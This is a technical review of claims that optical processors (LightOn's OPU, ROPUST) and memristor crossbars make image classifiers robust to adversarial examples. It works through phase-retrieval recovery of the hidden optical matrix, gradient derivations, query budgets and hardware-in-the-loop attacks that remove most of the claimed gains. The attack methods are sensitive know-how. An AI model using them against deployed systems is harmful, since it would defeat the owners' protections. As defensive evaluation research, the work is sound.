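The fourth attack in AutoAttack, Square Attack, needs no gradient, so it is the cleanest test of the new networks. They resisted it better than the original models did, but the ablation did not link this to any part of the defence. Cappelli and colleagues then left out the optical module. They kept a robust model's original design, retrained its final layer from scratch on unaltered images, and found the same gain against Square Attack.

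They describe the effect as unexplained. One possible explanation is that adversarial training sacrifices some accuracy on unaltered images, and retraining the last layer on such images recovers part of it. Square Attack is weaker than a good gradient attack on most networks, so it might fail to make the network misclassify the images it newly gets right. Another possible explanation is that retraining makes the scores a worse guide for Square Attack's random search. The retrained network without an OPU is fully differentiable, so PGD with exact gradients would show whether it is more robust than the original or only harder for Square Attack to fool.

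Whatever the explanation, this gain doesn't depend on light, a hidden matrix or DFA. So little in the AutoAttack results can be credited to the optical layer except its secrecy. An attacker who overcomes the secrecy still faces adversarially trained convolutional layers, which is an advantage of the *ROPUST* design over the first one, but those layers were there before LightOn added the OPU.

### What followed

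Cappelli and colleagues presented *ROPUST* at a workshop of the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning. No outside group appears to have replicated either of the two studies or published an attack on a network with a real OPU, though such work may exist.

LightOn was changing direction at the time. In *LightOn at NeurIPS2020*, its co-founder Carron still presented it as a hardware company and invited readers to try its processors through a cloud service, and in mid-2021 *ROPUST* described the OPU as available there. But LightOn (2024) says that it developed the processor in the years up to 2020 and has focused on generative AI since then. LuxProvide's company profile, *LIGHTON*, describes the cloud platform in the past tense. In its report on 2025, LightOn offers customers computing power on graphics cards. None of these documents announces that the OPU is no longer for sale or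 rent, but an outside group would probably need LightOn's cooperation to repeat the experiments on a real device.

Researchers still use the device. Photoniques (2026), a French optics magazine, reports that physicists at the Laboratoire Kastler Brossel in Paris worked with LightOn to train a network by DFA, using an OPU for the random multiplication central to the training rule. The OPU's matrix therefore replaces B, which carries the error during training, and not U, which every image passes through. Used this way, the OPU would not hide any layer of the finished network from an attacker.

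Researchers can do much of the work of testing the 2021 claims without the optical processor. A simulated matrix U with 512 columns and 8,000 rows has about 4 million complex entries and takes roughly 33 megabytes. With U in memory, they could use an ordinary computer to attack the network with gradients that are exact except at the threshold, and to try the bit-flipping and bit-matching attacks.

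## Recovering or imitating the hidden optical layer

An attacker who faces a real OPU does not have U in memory, but may be able to measure it. *Broadband Control of Light through Complex Media* (2026) explains that scattering is linear and deterministic, so a single matrix describes it completely. Optics researchers call this the transmission matrix, and they measure it to form images through materials such as paint or tissue. Measuring it is harder on an OPU because the inputs are binary and the camera records only brightness.

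### How phase retrieval works

Each entry of Ux is a complex number, with a magnitude and a phase (its angle). If the camera recorded both, an attacker could switch on one input at a time and read off U column by column. But the camera doesn't record the phases, so each reading gives only a quadratic equation in the unknown entries of U. Recovering the missing phases is called phase retrieval.

Laboratories often avoid the problem by adding a second beam of light as a reference. Six years before LightOn's two defence papers, *Reference-less measurement of the transmission matrix of a highly scattering material* (Drémeau, Liutkus and colleagues, 2015) showed how to measure the matrix without one, using only binary patterns and brightness readings.

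In *Don't take it lightly*, Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues (2019) treated phase retrieval as a geometry problem. Each entry of Ux is a point in the complex plane, and the camera reading is its squared distance from the origin. If the user sends x − v instead of x, where v is another known pattern, the reading is the squared distance between the points for x and v. A point can be located from its distances to three fixed points, called anchors, that don't lie on one line. Gupta and colleagues find the anchors' positions from the distances between them. Rotating or mirroring the whole plane changes none of these distances, so the method can't determine the overall phase of each row of U or distinguish the row from its complex conjugate.

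Later that year, Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues used the same idea to recover U itself in *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry* (2019). They sent many known patterns, located the outputs in the plane, and solved a system of linear equations for the matrix. With well-chosen patterns, the computing time for an M by N matrix grows only as MN log N. For a 65,536 by 4,096 matrix, an earlier method took over three hours on a graphics card, while theirs took about six minutes on an ordinary processor. They took their measurements on a real OPU through LightOn's public cloud service.

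### What recovery costs

Cappelli and colleagues call this the fastest known method but argue that it is still too slow and imprecise to threaten a large layer. For a matrix of about 10⁵ by 10⁴, they say it takes 72 minutes to reach a relative error of 32% and 19 hours to reach 8%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The 72 minutes and the 32.0% match the largest case that Gupta and colleagues report, but their 32% is the error in images reconstructed with the matrix, not in the matrix itself. Reconstructing an image is a second phase retrieval problem, and its error depends on how many outputs are available. For 1,024 inputs, the error falls from 10.2% with 32 outputs per input to 6.2% with 128, even though the method recovers each row of the matrix in the same way. The 19 hours appears to be an extrapolation, because Cappelli and colleagues assume that halving the error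 takes four times as long, which turns 72 minutes at 32% into 19 hours at 8%.

The layer in their white-box experiments was also much smaller, with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. Gupta and colleagues recovered a matrix with eight times as many entries in 58 seconds, so by their scaling rule, recovering the smaller one would take about six seconds.

Cappelli and colleagues consider memory the main obstacle to recovering the matrix, because the calibration patterns and readings take up far more space than the matrix itself. This memory requirement could protect a layer with a million inputs and outputs, but neither defence paper tests a layer that large.

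### The phase retrieval attack on *ROPUST*

In *ROPUST*, Cappelli and colleagues tested what an attacker gains from partial knowledge of U. They modelled the attacker's estimate as a mixture of the real matrix and an unrelated random matrix R:

U′ = αU + (1 − α)R

The attacker's knowledge of U ranges from none at α = 0 to exact at α = 1. The experiments also varied the share of columns the attacker had recovered at all, with random numbers in the others. The attack was the cross-entropy version of PGD from AutoAttack, with U′ in place of U in the backward pass.

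Robust accuracy dropped sharply once the estimate passed a certain quality, and the paper acknowledges that crude knowledge of the matrix seems to be enough for an attack. We would expect this because even an equal mixture has a correlation of 0.71 with U, whereas unrelated directions in 512 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.04. PGD also tolerates large errors in the size of each gradient component because it uses only the sign.

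Cappelli and colleagues defend the OPU by arguing that real attackers don't get even this far. Phase retrieval looks for a matrix that reproduces the outputs, and they say such a matrix may approximate the outputs well without resembling U. Based on numerical experiments, they estimate that an attack using the method of Gupta and colleagues would remove only part of the added robustness.

### Why matching the outputs is enough

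The following derivation is not taken from any of these papers. Let u be one row of U and x a pattern of bits. The camera reading for that row is

y = |Σⱼ uⱼxⱼ|² = xᵀQx, with Qⱼₖ = Re(ūⱼuₖ)

The imaginary parts cancel because x is real. The gradient of the reading is 2Qx, so both the reading and its gradient depend on the row only through Q. Multiplying the whole row by one phase factor, or replacing it with its complex conjugate, leaves Q unchanged. Phase retrieval leaves only these two ambiguities, and the attacker doesn't need to resolve them.

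An attacker can work out Q from the camera readings. Switching on input j alone gives Qⱼⱼ, and switching on j and k together gives Qⱼⱼ + Qₖₖ + 2Qⱼₖ. For a row with two entries, u = (1 + i, 2 − i), the first input alone gives 2, the second alone gives 5, and both together give |3|² = 9, so Q₁₂ = (9 − 2 − 5)/2 = 1. With both inputs on, the gradient is 2Qx = (6, 12), which the attacker can calculate without knowing any phase.

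Now suppose that phase retrieval returns the row multiplied by i, which is (−1 + i, 1 + 2i). The readings are still 2, 5 and 9, and the gradient is still (6, 12). If each row of a recovered matrix had its own random phase, the matrix would still give exactly the right gradients, even though it would have almost no correlation with U and an entry-by-entry comparison would place it near α = 0.

The derivative formula 2 · Re(s̄ᵢUᵢⱼ) contains both the complex output sᵢ and the matrix entry Uᵢⱼ, so the attacker has to take both from the recovered matrix. Combining the true output, 3, with the rotated row gives (−6, 6), which has the wrong sign for the first input. Cappelli and colleagues describe replacing the transpose of U with the retrieved matrix. If they took the complex outputs from the real matrix in their simulation, the phases would not have matched, and the attack would have looked much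 weaker than it is.

For this layer, a recovered matrix that reproduces the outputs well, even if not exactly, also gives good gradients, whether or not it resembles U. If the matrix predicts how an output varies over random patterns, with each input on half the time, to within a relative error of 10%, then its predictions of the effects of flipping single bits have a relative error of at most about 14%, because the output is quadratic in the bits. Both figures are root-mean-square averages.

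Without noise, the attack takes 131,328 queries for 512 inputs, one for each of the 512 single patterns and 130,816 pairs. Each query returns all 8,000 outputs, so the attacker measures every row in parallel. *Light-in-the-loop* (2020) reports 1,500 projections per second for a version of the optical system with a reference beam. At that speed, the queries would take about 88 seconds.

Most of the pair measurements are unnecessary. Once the attacker has measured each input alone and every pair that contains input 1 or input 2, the geometry determines the rest of the row, unless the first two entries lie on one line through the origin. That takes 512 + 511 + 510 = 1,533 queries, or about one second.

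### Noise, rounding and access

Real readings are noisy, and the camera rounds them to whole numbers from 0 to 255. On the OPU that Gupta and colleagues used, readings below about 6 were unreliable. A single active input is therefore too dim to measure at a normal exposure. If a pattern with 256 active inputs gives an average reading of 50, one input alone averages about 0.2, which the camera will usually record as zero.

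Attackers can get around this by using brighter patterns. For any pattern a, and any pattern x that uses only inputs already active in a,

|u·a|² + |u·x|² − |u·(a − x)|² = 2aᵀQx

and all three terms on the left are camera readings. Ohana, Hesslow and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Optical Random Projections Without Holography*, used this identity on a real OPU, with every input active in a, to make the device compute linear projections. They were not attacking anything, but 2Qa is the gradient of the output at pattern a, so their method in effect measures the OPU's gradient at that pattern, up to a known scale. In a test in which the results for two patterns should have added up exactly to the result for a third, the error was about 13 times smaller than the typical spread of the results. They attribute it mainly to camera noise. *Sequential Transmission Matrix Evaluation Via Spatiotemporal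 Transmitted Modes Decomposition* (2020) also combines three brightness readings in this way, using a ground-glass diffuser.

Noise slows recovery but does not prevent it. *Photonic Differential Privacy with Direct Feedback Alignment* (Ohana, Medina Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) uses the OPU's own noise during training to limit what a network can reveal about its training data. But that noise changes with every run while the matrix stays the same, so more measurements give a better estimate of the matrix. *Compressive Clustering with an Optical Processing Unit* (2022) treats the noise as Gaussian and estimates the matrix by sending a standard set of patterns and solving linear equations. In the analysis by Gupta and colleagues, the error falls with the square root of the number of anchors, even with coarse rounding and many missing readings.

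To recover a matrix with 1,024 inputs, Gupta and colleagues used 20 anchors and two sets of patterns, each with 1.5 patterns per input. With the same settings, a layer with 512 inputs would take about 31,000 readings, or 20 seconds at 1,500 per second. No one has tested how well an attack would work with a matrix recovered this way from a real device, but the sharp drop in *ROPUST* suggests that the matrix need not be very accurate.

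The attacker must be able to send the OPU chosen bits and read the intensities. This can be done remotely, as Gupta and colleagues did over the internet. An intruder who only copies the host computer's files does not get U, but one who controls the host while the OPU is connected can send it patterns just as the owner does. The owner could prevent this by sealing the OPU and the layers around it in one tamper-resistant unit that accepts only images and returns only class scores.

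### Replacing the matrix

Cappelli and colleagues suggest regularly switching to a new wavelength, which changes the matrix. This works well against an attacker who had access only once, because the Q for the old matrix is useless for the new one, but less well against an attacker who still has access. Training the *ROPUST* module for a new matrix takes at least about ten minutes, whereas measuring and recovering a matrix of its size would take about half a minute on the figures above. The attacker would therefore know each new matrix for most of the time it was in use.

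The owner could prepare classifiers for many wavelengths and switch between them quickly. But each wavelength produces the same matrix as long as the rest of the optical setup stays the same, so an attacker could collect matrices too. Neither defence paper tests whether adversarial images made for one matrix still fool the network after the matrix changes. Some probably would, because the convolutional layers stay the same.

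### Attackers who see only images and scores

If the OPU is in a sealed unit or behind an online service, the attacker can send images and read class probabilities but cannot choose the OPU's input bits directly. Suppose, however, that this attacker has a copy of the digital weights and can therefore calculate the bits z for any image. The derivation of Q then goes one step further. The last layer adds up the OPU's outputs with weights W₃, so apart from a constant the score for class c is

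score = Σᵢ (W₃)cᵢ · zᵀQᵢz = zᵀP꜀z, with P꜀ = Σᵢ (W₃)cᵢQᵢ

All 8,000 outputs can be reduced to one symmetric matrix per class, with 131,328 distinct entries. The logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so each query gives a linear equation in the difference between the matrices for every pair of classes. Without noise, about 131,000 sufficiently varied images would determine these matrix differences. PGD needs only these differences, so the attacker would not have to find U.

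The query attacks in the first defence paper used up to 15,000 queries per image, so this one-time total equals the maximum for about nine images. The true number of queries could be much higher, since real images produce similar bits, the OPU rounds its outputs and a service may round its probabilities, but an approximate fit might need fewer. Neither defence paper tries this attack.

An attacker without the digital weights can still train a surrogate model on the target's scores and run PGD on it, a method researchers have also used against crossbars. The argument that matching outputs is not enough is stronger here, because many functions that give the same outputs on ordinary photographs can have different gradients. For the OPU, similar outputs imply similar gradients only because the attacker knows the layer's formula and its input bits.

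Experiments are therefore needed to show how well such a surrogate would work against an OPU network. The transfer tests in the two defence papers don't measure this, because the attackers in them did not train their models on the defended network's scores. Changing the matrix would probably help little, because the surrogate imitates the network's answers, and the owner retrains the classifier to give nearly the same answers as before.

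### Keys and physical unclonable functions

The OPU's matrix U makes a poor key, even though the OPU formally complies with Kerckhoffs' principle because its formula is public and only the matrix is secret. Cipher designers aim to protect the key even from an attacker who can choose inputs and see the outputs, and they make sure a nearly correct key is useless. With an OPU, each reading gives a linear equation in the entries of Q, and a nearly correct matrix is almost as useful to an attacker as the exact one.

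Security researchers have already had this experience with physical unclonable functions (PUFs), devices whose responses to chosen inputs can serve as a fingerprint because random variations in manufacturing make each device unique. *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (Lachner, 2023) describes how Pappu and colleagues made the first optical PUF in 2002 by shining a laser through glass spheres set in epoxy, with the position and angle of the beam as the input. In 2013, Rührmair and colleagues built a compact version with no moving parts that is very similar to an OPU. A grid of pixels, each on or off, lights the scattering material, and a sensor records the pattern.

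Rührmair and colleagues used machine learning to predict the raw light patterns of the compact PUF very accurately, but they found no such weakness in a device like Pappu's. Lachner trained linear models and neural networks on data from simulated devices and a real compact PUF. One attack predicted the simulated outputs almost perfectly. On the real data, all the models met his criterion for a successful attack. He traces the weakness to the scattering being linear, as it also is in the OPU.

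A PUF can hide its raw patterns by releasing only a short string of bits calculated from them. The attack by Rührmair and colleagues assumed access to the raw patterns. But an OPU in a neural network has to pass its raw intensities to the next layer, so anyone who controls the host can see them.

In *Unified In‐Memory Hardware Security Enabled by an Entropy Landscape*, Park and Kim (2026) combine a PUF, a random number generator and encryption in a 32-by-32 crossbar, partly because intruders can extract keys from digital storage. An OPU also keeps its secret out of digital storage, unlike a network whose weights are saved in a file, but this does not limit what an attacker can learn from the device's responses. In their August 2026 review, *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security*, Zhong, Dai and colleagues still list chips that resist machine-learning attacks as a goal for future work.

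Some photonics researchers are working towards that goal, as in *Designing a Photonic Physically Unclonable Function Having Resilience to Machine Learning Attacks* (2024) and *Machine Learning Resistant Amorphous Silicon Physically Unclonable Functions (PUFs)* (2024). In an OPU, a scattering material that responded nonlinearly to light would invalidate the formula for Q, but an attacker with direct access could still use the bit-flipping attack, which doesn't need a formula.

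## Simulations of memristor crossbars

If an attacker copies the stored weights of a crossbar network, the copy lacks only the circuit's errors, so any protection has to come from those errors.

Most of the evidence on this gap comes from simulations of crossbars built from memristors, also called resistive memory devices. A common type is resistive random-access memory (RRAM). Real test chips are often too small to hold a modern image classifier, but in simulation researchers can run one on thousands of images and vary the size of the errors.

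### Where the errors come from

The devices in a crossbar have write and read errors, and the crossbar also loses voltage to resistance in the circuit that supplies each input (the source), the wires, and the circuit that reads each column (the sink). A device's conductance can also change with the voltage across it.

A simplified column with sink resistance R and no other errors shows how the losses build up. The output current I raises the voltage of the column to IR, so each device has only Vᵢ − IR across it. Adding up the currents gives I = Σᵢ Gᵢ(Vᵢ − IR), and therefore

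I = (Σᵢ GᵢVᵢ) / (1 + R · Σᵢ Gᵢ)

The top of the fraction is the ideal result. The share of current lost grows with the column's total conductance, so errors are largest in large crossbars with low ON resistances (the lowest resistance a device can have). Suppose R is 500 ohms and every device is at an ON resistance of 100,000 ohms. A column of 64 devices then loses 24% of its current, and a column of 32 loses 14%. With an ON resistance of 300,000 ohms, a column of 64 loses 10%.

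The non-ideality factor (NF) expresses the size of the errors as a single number:

NF = average of (ideal output − actual output) / ideal output

Roy and colleagues simulated three crossbars. The most accurate, with 64 rows and 64 columns and an ON resistance of 300,000 ohms, had an NF of 0.07. The other two had an ON resistance of 100,000 ohms. Their NFs were 0.14 with 32 rows and 32 columns, and 0.26 with 64 of each. The simplified column gives the same ranking.

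In the simplified column, the share lost doesn't depend on the inputs, so the column still computes a weighted sum, but with different weights. The same is true of any crossbar made entirely of fixed resistances. An attacker who knew the effective weights could run backpropagation exactly. If a device's conductance changes with voltage, the output is no longer a weighted sum of the inputs.

### Emulating a crossbar with a small neural network

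The circuit simulator HSPICE can calculate the output of such a circuit, but running it for every multiplication in a large network would take far too long. Roy and colleagues instead used GENIEx, a two-layer neural network that predicts the output currents from the input voltages and the conductances. They trained it on HSPICE results for many combinations of voltages and conductances.

To run an image classifier, the simulation cuts each weight matrix into blocks the size of a crossbar. A single device can store only a few distinct levels, so the simulation also splits each weight into slices of a few bits and puts the slices on separate crossbars. GENIEx predicts the output of each crossbar, and the simulation adds the results using ordinary digital arithmetic. An error in one layer changes the inputs to the next, so errors build up through the network.

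The emulator always gives the same output for the same input, so an attacker has no random noise to average out. It is also an ordinary differentiable network, so anyone who has it can calculate the gradient of the output currents with respect to the input voltages, including the part due to the errors, even though a real crossbar doesn't provide this gradient.

### Attackers who do not know about the crossbar

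Roy and colleagues trained ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then moved them to the simulated crossbars without retraining. In the first tests, the attacker doesn't know that the target runs on analog hardware and creates every adversarial image using an exact digital copy of the network. The white-box attacker knows the copy's weights and runs 30 steps of PGD on it. The surrogate attacker trains three other networks to imitate the copy's scores and runs PGD on those. A third attacker runs Square Attack on the copy with 1,000 queries.

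The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show two software defences, rounding the input to 4 bits and stochastic activation pruning, which Roy and colleagues tested in the same way.

| Attack | Digital | NF 0.07 | NF 0.14 | NF 0.26 | 4-bit input | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.44% | 90.35% | 90.42% | 88.34% | 89.84% | 79.76% |
| White-box PGD, 1/255 | 19.64% | 17.56% | 46.12% | 54.98% | 55.29% | 64.26% |
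| White-box PGD, 2/255 | 0.51% | 0.45% | 8.51% | 17.22% | 14.94% | 44.85% |
| Surrogate PGD, 4/255 | 18.91% | 17.15% | 26.60% | 30.35% | 31.89% | 40.19% |
| Square Attack, 4/255 | 9.29% | 36.47% | 73.79% | 71.18% | 75.85% | 68.84% |

(The paper's text gives 0.60% instead of 17.56% for the most accurate crossbar at 1/255. That is the table's figure for ImageNet, so it is probably a slip.)

The least accurate crossbar raises the network's accuracy by 35 percentage points at an attack budget of 1/255, but most of this protection is gone at 2/255, and the common budget is 8/255. The most accurate crossbar gives no protection against PGD. Engineers normally try to reduce crossbar errors, so better hardware would offer less of this protection.

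The crossbars also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy falls by only 4 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the least accurate crossbar lowers it from 71.42% to 55.48%. Roy and colleagues accept that the crossbars fall short of the software defences, but argue that the crossbars provide robustness without extra computation.

Pruning keeps higher accuracy against PGD than every crossbar, although Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had reduced pruning's accuracy to 0% two years earlier, at a budget of about 8/255. On ImageNet, Roy and colleagues also tested random padding, another defence that attacks had reduced to 0% accuracy in 2018. It kept 44.3% accuracy at 1/255, compared with 10.3% for the least accurate crossbar. Because two broken defences do this well on the test, a good result can't show that a defence is sound. The test mainly measures how far the defended network differs from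 the copy that the attacker used.

The Square Attack results are weaker evidence than they look, even though the attack needs no gradient. The attacker sent all the queries to the digital copy, which makes this a transfer attack on the crossbar. Square Attack also stops as soon as the copy gets an image wrong, so the finished image usually lies just beyond the copy's decision boundary, and a small change to the network can be enough to put the image back on the correct side. Roy and colleagues conclude from the results that the hardware changes the network's decisions in a way that makes it more robust, but rounding the input to 4 bits worked slightly better than any of the crossbars.

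### The first hardware-in-the-loop attacks

Roy and colleagues then let the attacker use a crossbar while building the adversarial images, and called this a hardware-in-the-loop attack. In the white-box version, the attacker runs each image forwards through the crossbar and records the values at every layer. The attacker then applies BPDA, using the recorded values in the backward pass but replacing the crossbar's multiplications with exact multiplications by the stored weights.

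In the surrogate version, the attacker trains the three imitation networks on the crossbar's scores instead of on the digital copy's. The table compares both kinds of attacker on the least accurate crossbar.

| Test | Digital network | Crossbar, attacker unaware | Crossbar in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white-box, 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| CIFAR-10, white-box, 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
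| CIFAR-10, surrogate, 4/255 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |
| CIFAR-100, white-box, 1/255 | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% |
| ImageNet, white-box, 1/255 | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% |

About three quarters of the gain on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 disappears once the attacker uses the crossbar. At 2/255, accuracy is close to zero.

Even the 9 points that remain at 1/255 may not be real robustness, because the attack still calculated each layer's gradient from the intended weights and not from what the crossbar actually does. In this simulation, the attacker could have run backpropagation through GENIEx as well, using substitute gradients only for the rounding steps. Roy and colleagues did not report such an attack, so 28.84% is an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy at 1/255.

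The surrogate attack reduced accuracy to 1.27% on the crossbar without needing its weights or derivatives, compared with 18.91% on the digital network. The images that fooled the crossbar would probably have fooled the digital network too, because they also reduced accuracy to 1.95% on the most accurate crossbar, which otherwise behaves almost like digital hardware. The gap therefore doesn't show that the crossbar is more fragile. For some reason, surrogates trained on the crossbar's scores produced much stronger attacks than surrogates trained on exact scores.

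The crossbar's large gain in accuracy under Square Attack in the earlier test also disappeared when the attack queried the crossbar itself. At 8/255, the crossbar with an NF of 0.14 kept 66.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the digital network kept 67.5%. Because the emulation was slow, Roy and colleagues allowed only 30 queries per image, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack, which is too few to show much about how either would fare against a determined attacker.

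An attacker might own a different crossbar from the one in the target. When Roy and colleagues built white-box attacks on the least accurate crossbar and used them against the most accurate one, accuracy at 1/255 was 43.45%. An attacker who ignored the hardware would have reduced it to 17.56%, so attacks built on the wrong crossbar were weaker than attacks that didn't model a crossbar at all. Roy and colleagues suggest that differences between chips could hinder attackers. But an attacker can try images from several models, or build one image that works on all of them, and the surrogate attacks transferred well between the three crossbars.

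### A measure that rewards lost accuracy

Another simulation study, *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee and Panda, 2020), claimed that crossbars protect networks even when the attacker uses the hardware. The study mapped two VGG networks to crossbars with 16, 32 or 64 rows and columns. It included resistance in the wires, sources and sinks, and random variation of 10% in each conductance. It reported that robustness improved by more than 10 to 20%.

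Their measure of robustness is the adversarial loss, defined as accuracy without an attack minus accuracy under attack, so a smaller loss counts as better. This measure can favor the worse classifier. A classifier that falls from 50% to 0% has a loss of 50 points, while one that falls from 90% to 20% has a loss of 70, even though the second is more accurate both with and without an attack. Crossbar errors lower accuracy on unaltered images, which can reduce the loss even if accuracy under attack does not improve.

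Bhattacharjee and Panda found that PGD attacks reduced accuracy less on larger crossbars and on those with lower device resistances. Both changes also increase the crossbar's errors, so accuracy could have fallen less because it was already lower before the attack. They did not retrain the networks to recover the lost accuracy.

The attacks raise a separate doubt. For each crossbar, Bhattacharjee and Panda made one set of adversarial images using the digital network and another using the loss from the crossbar network. On CIFAR-10 with the smallest crossbar and a budget of 32/255, PGD images made on the digital network lowered the crossbar network's accuracy by 78.41 points, while those made on the crossbar network lowered it by 73.92. The attacker with better information therefore did about 4.5 points less damage. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 added only about 2 points to the damage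 from the crossbar-made images.

Bhattacharjee and Panda attribute the robustness to gradient obfuscation. But their simulation represents the errors by replacing one set of weights with another, much like the simplified column. Backpropagation through the new weights should give useful gradients, and an attack that uses them should do more damage than a transfer attack. The hardware attack was probably too weak to measure how robust the crossbar network was.

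Paudel, Pentsos and Tragoudas, in *On the Resiliency of an Analog Memristive Architecture against Adversarial Attacks*, also report that an analog design resists attacks better than its software version. Their design uses analog circuits for the activation functions as well as the multiplications, which adds another source of error.

### Adversarially trained networks on crossbars

Adversarial training gives a network robustness that does not depend on hidden gradients, so a crossbar might add to that robustness. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tests ResNets trained with PGD, at perturbation limits from 2/255 to 8/255, on two of the crossbars from the earlier study. The attacker knew the weights but not the hardware, and used 50 steps of PGD.

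The table shows their results for a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 and the crossbar with an NF of 0.26.

| Training | Hardware | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Digital | 89.9% | 1.0% | about 0% |
| Ordinary | Crossbar | 86.5% | 6.5% | about 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | Digital | 84.6% | 69.4% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | Crossbar | 76.0% | 66.3% | 27.8% |
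| Adversarial, budget 6/255 | Digital | 75.2% | 67.3% | 37.7% |
| Adversarial, budget 6/255 | Crossbar | 69.3% | 62.9% | 42.2% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the crossbar does not make the normally trained network more robust, even though the attacker does not account for the hardware. Nearly all the robustness in the table comes from adversarial training.

Crossbar errors also reduce accuracy more in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. On this crossbar, adversarially trained networks lost an average of 10.3 points of accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 6.4 for ordinary networks, and one lost 20. Tao and colleagues compared the digital and analog values at each layer and found that the errors in later layers were larger, relative to the signal, in the adversarially trained networks. They suggest that adversarial training leads to weights where even small changes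 raise the loss steeply.

Under PGD, the crossbar tends to help only when the attack budget is larger than the training budget. Tao and colleagues explain that the crossbar's errors make the network misclassify some images it would have got right, but also spoil some attacks made for the digital copy. When the attack budget is small, an adversarially trained network already resists most attacks, so the errors cause more misclassifications than they prevent. Even above the training budget, the crossbar doesn't always help. On CIFAR-100, a network trained at 6/255 and attacked at 8/255 was about 2 points less accurate on this crossbar than on digital hardware.

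They propose training with a smaller budget and relying on the crossbar for the rest of the robustness. In the table, the network trained at 2/255 and run on the crossbar is about as accurate on unaltered images as the digital network trained at 6/255. But under PGD at 8/255, the digital network is 10 points more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the digital network trained at 6/255 does better in all three tests. The proposal may still help someone who has to use a crossbar to save energy, because some networks trained at 2/255 do better on it than networks trained with larger budgets.

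All of these gains depend on the attacker not using the crossbar. Tao and colleagues note that hardware-in-the-loop attacks had greatly reduced the gains for ordinary networks, but they did not run such attacks on the adversarially trained ones. Their Square Attack results, with gains of up to 20 to 30 points at 16/255, also come from queries to a digital copy.

Tao and colleagues tested whether ordinary noise has the same effect by adding Gaussian noise after each layer on digital hardware, with the same average and spread as the crossbar's errors. This gave networks trained at 2/255 at most about 5 points of extra accuracy under PGD, roughly half of what the crossbar gave. They conclude that crossbar errors have protective qualities that random noise lacks.

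But the emulated errors are the same on every run and depend on the image, so they can consistently move the network's decision boundaries away from those of the attacker's copy. That would hinder an unaware attacker more than noise does. However, an attacker who runs the crossbar could follow the shift, which is impossible with fresh noise, so this extra protection may be the easiest part to remove.

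### Training networks to tolerate the errors

Engineers would normally train a network to cope with the errors of the crossbar it will run on. Cherupally, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the accuracy and robustness of RRAM-based in-memory computing*, did this with errors measured on real RRAM chips, but ran the networks in emulation.

The chips add up 64 products at a time and convert the result to one of eight digital levels. The same sum can give different levels on different runs. Cherupally and colleagues took 128,000 measurements to estimate how often each sum leads to each level. For each sum in the simulated network, the program draws a level at random with these probabilities. Training with the same random draws raised the accuracy of a 4-bit ResNet on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from about 79% to about 91% on the emulated hardware.

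The test of adversarial robustness attacked the target network with images made by running PGD on a full-precision substitute trained to imitate it. White-box PGD would have made the target look more robust than it is, because the conversion to eight levels blocks the gradient. Adding the chip noise to training and inference improved accuracy under the substitute attack by up to about 6 points. With adversarial training as well, the improvement was up to 25%, which includes the effect of the adversarial training itself.

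Attacking through a substitute that imitates the target is a better test than attacking through an unrelated network, but it isn't a full adaptive attack. Cherupally and colleagues already had most of what they needed for a full one. They trained through the conversion step with a straight-through estimator, which lets the gradient pass as if the step were smooth, as BPDA does. An attacker could use that estimator with the target's own weights and average the gradients over many random draws. This would show how much of the 6 points depends on the substitute being a poor match.

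*Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent study of this kind. It reports that training a memristor network to cope with hardware errors makes it significantly more robust to adversarial attacks, even when the designers have limited knowledge of the errors that will occur in use.

Such training may teach a network to rely less on any single weight, which could make it more robust on any hardware. But an attack built on an error-free copy can also fail because the errors have changed the network being attacked. Running PGD through the network with its errors included would distinguish between these explanations. This should be easy in a simulation, where a fixed device error is just a wrong weight. Gao and colleagues found in software that training a network to handle a defence's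 random changes made attacks succeed more often, so tolerating errors may not always make a network more resistant to attacks.

A University of Tokyo research group combines both methods, according to its project page, *Adversarial training*. The group injects device variation into the weights of adversarially trained networks to keep them accurate, and says that errors in writing the weights can add robustness without extra hardware.

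### Attacks that exploit device variation

Crossbar errors can also help an attacker. *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared adversarially trained networks on a graphics processor and on simulated RRAM. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 49.68% on the graphics processor to 30.90% on the RRAM, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 85.11% to 91.13%.

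They attribute the drop in accuracy under attack to device variation. But they had also trained the RRAM network to tolerate variation, and its accuracy on unaltered images rose by 6 points, which suggests that this training changed the weights considerably. It may have undone part of the adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Running the RRAM network's weights on exact hardware would show how much of the drop comes from the devices.

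Lv and colleagues then designed VADER, an attack that uses measurements of how the devices on a particular chip deviate from their intended values. It starts with an ordinary adversarial image and further changes a few pixels where the chip's errors have the most influence. In their simulations, VADER fooled the adversarially trained networks on nearly every image, while PGD mostly failed. A version that made the same kind of changes without information about the chip did only slightly better than PGD.

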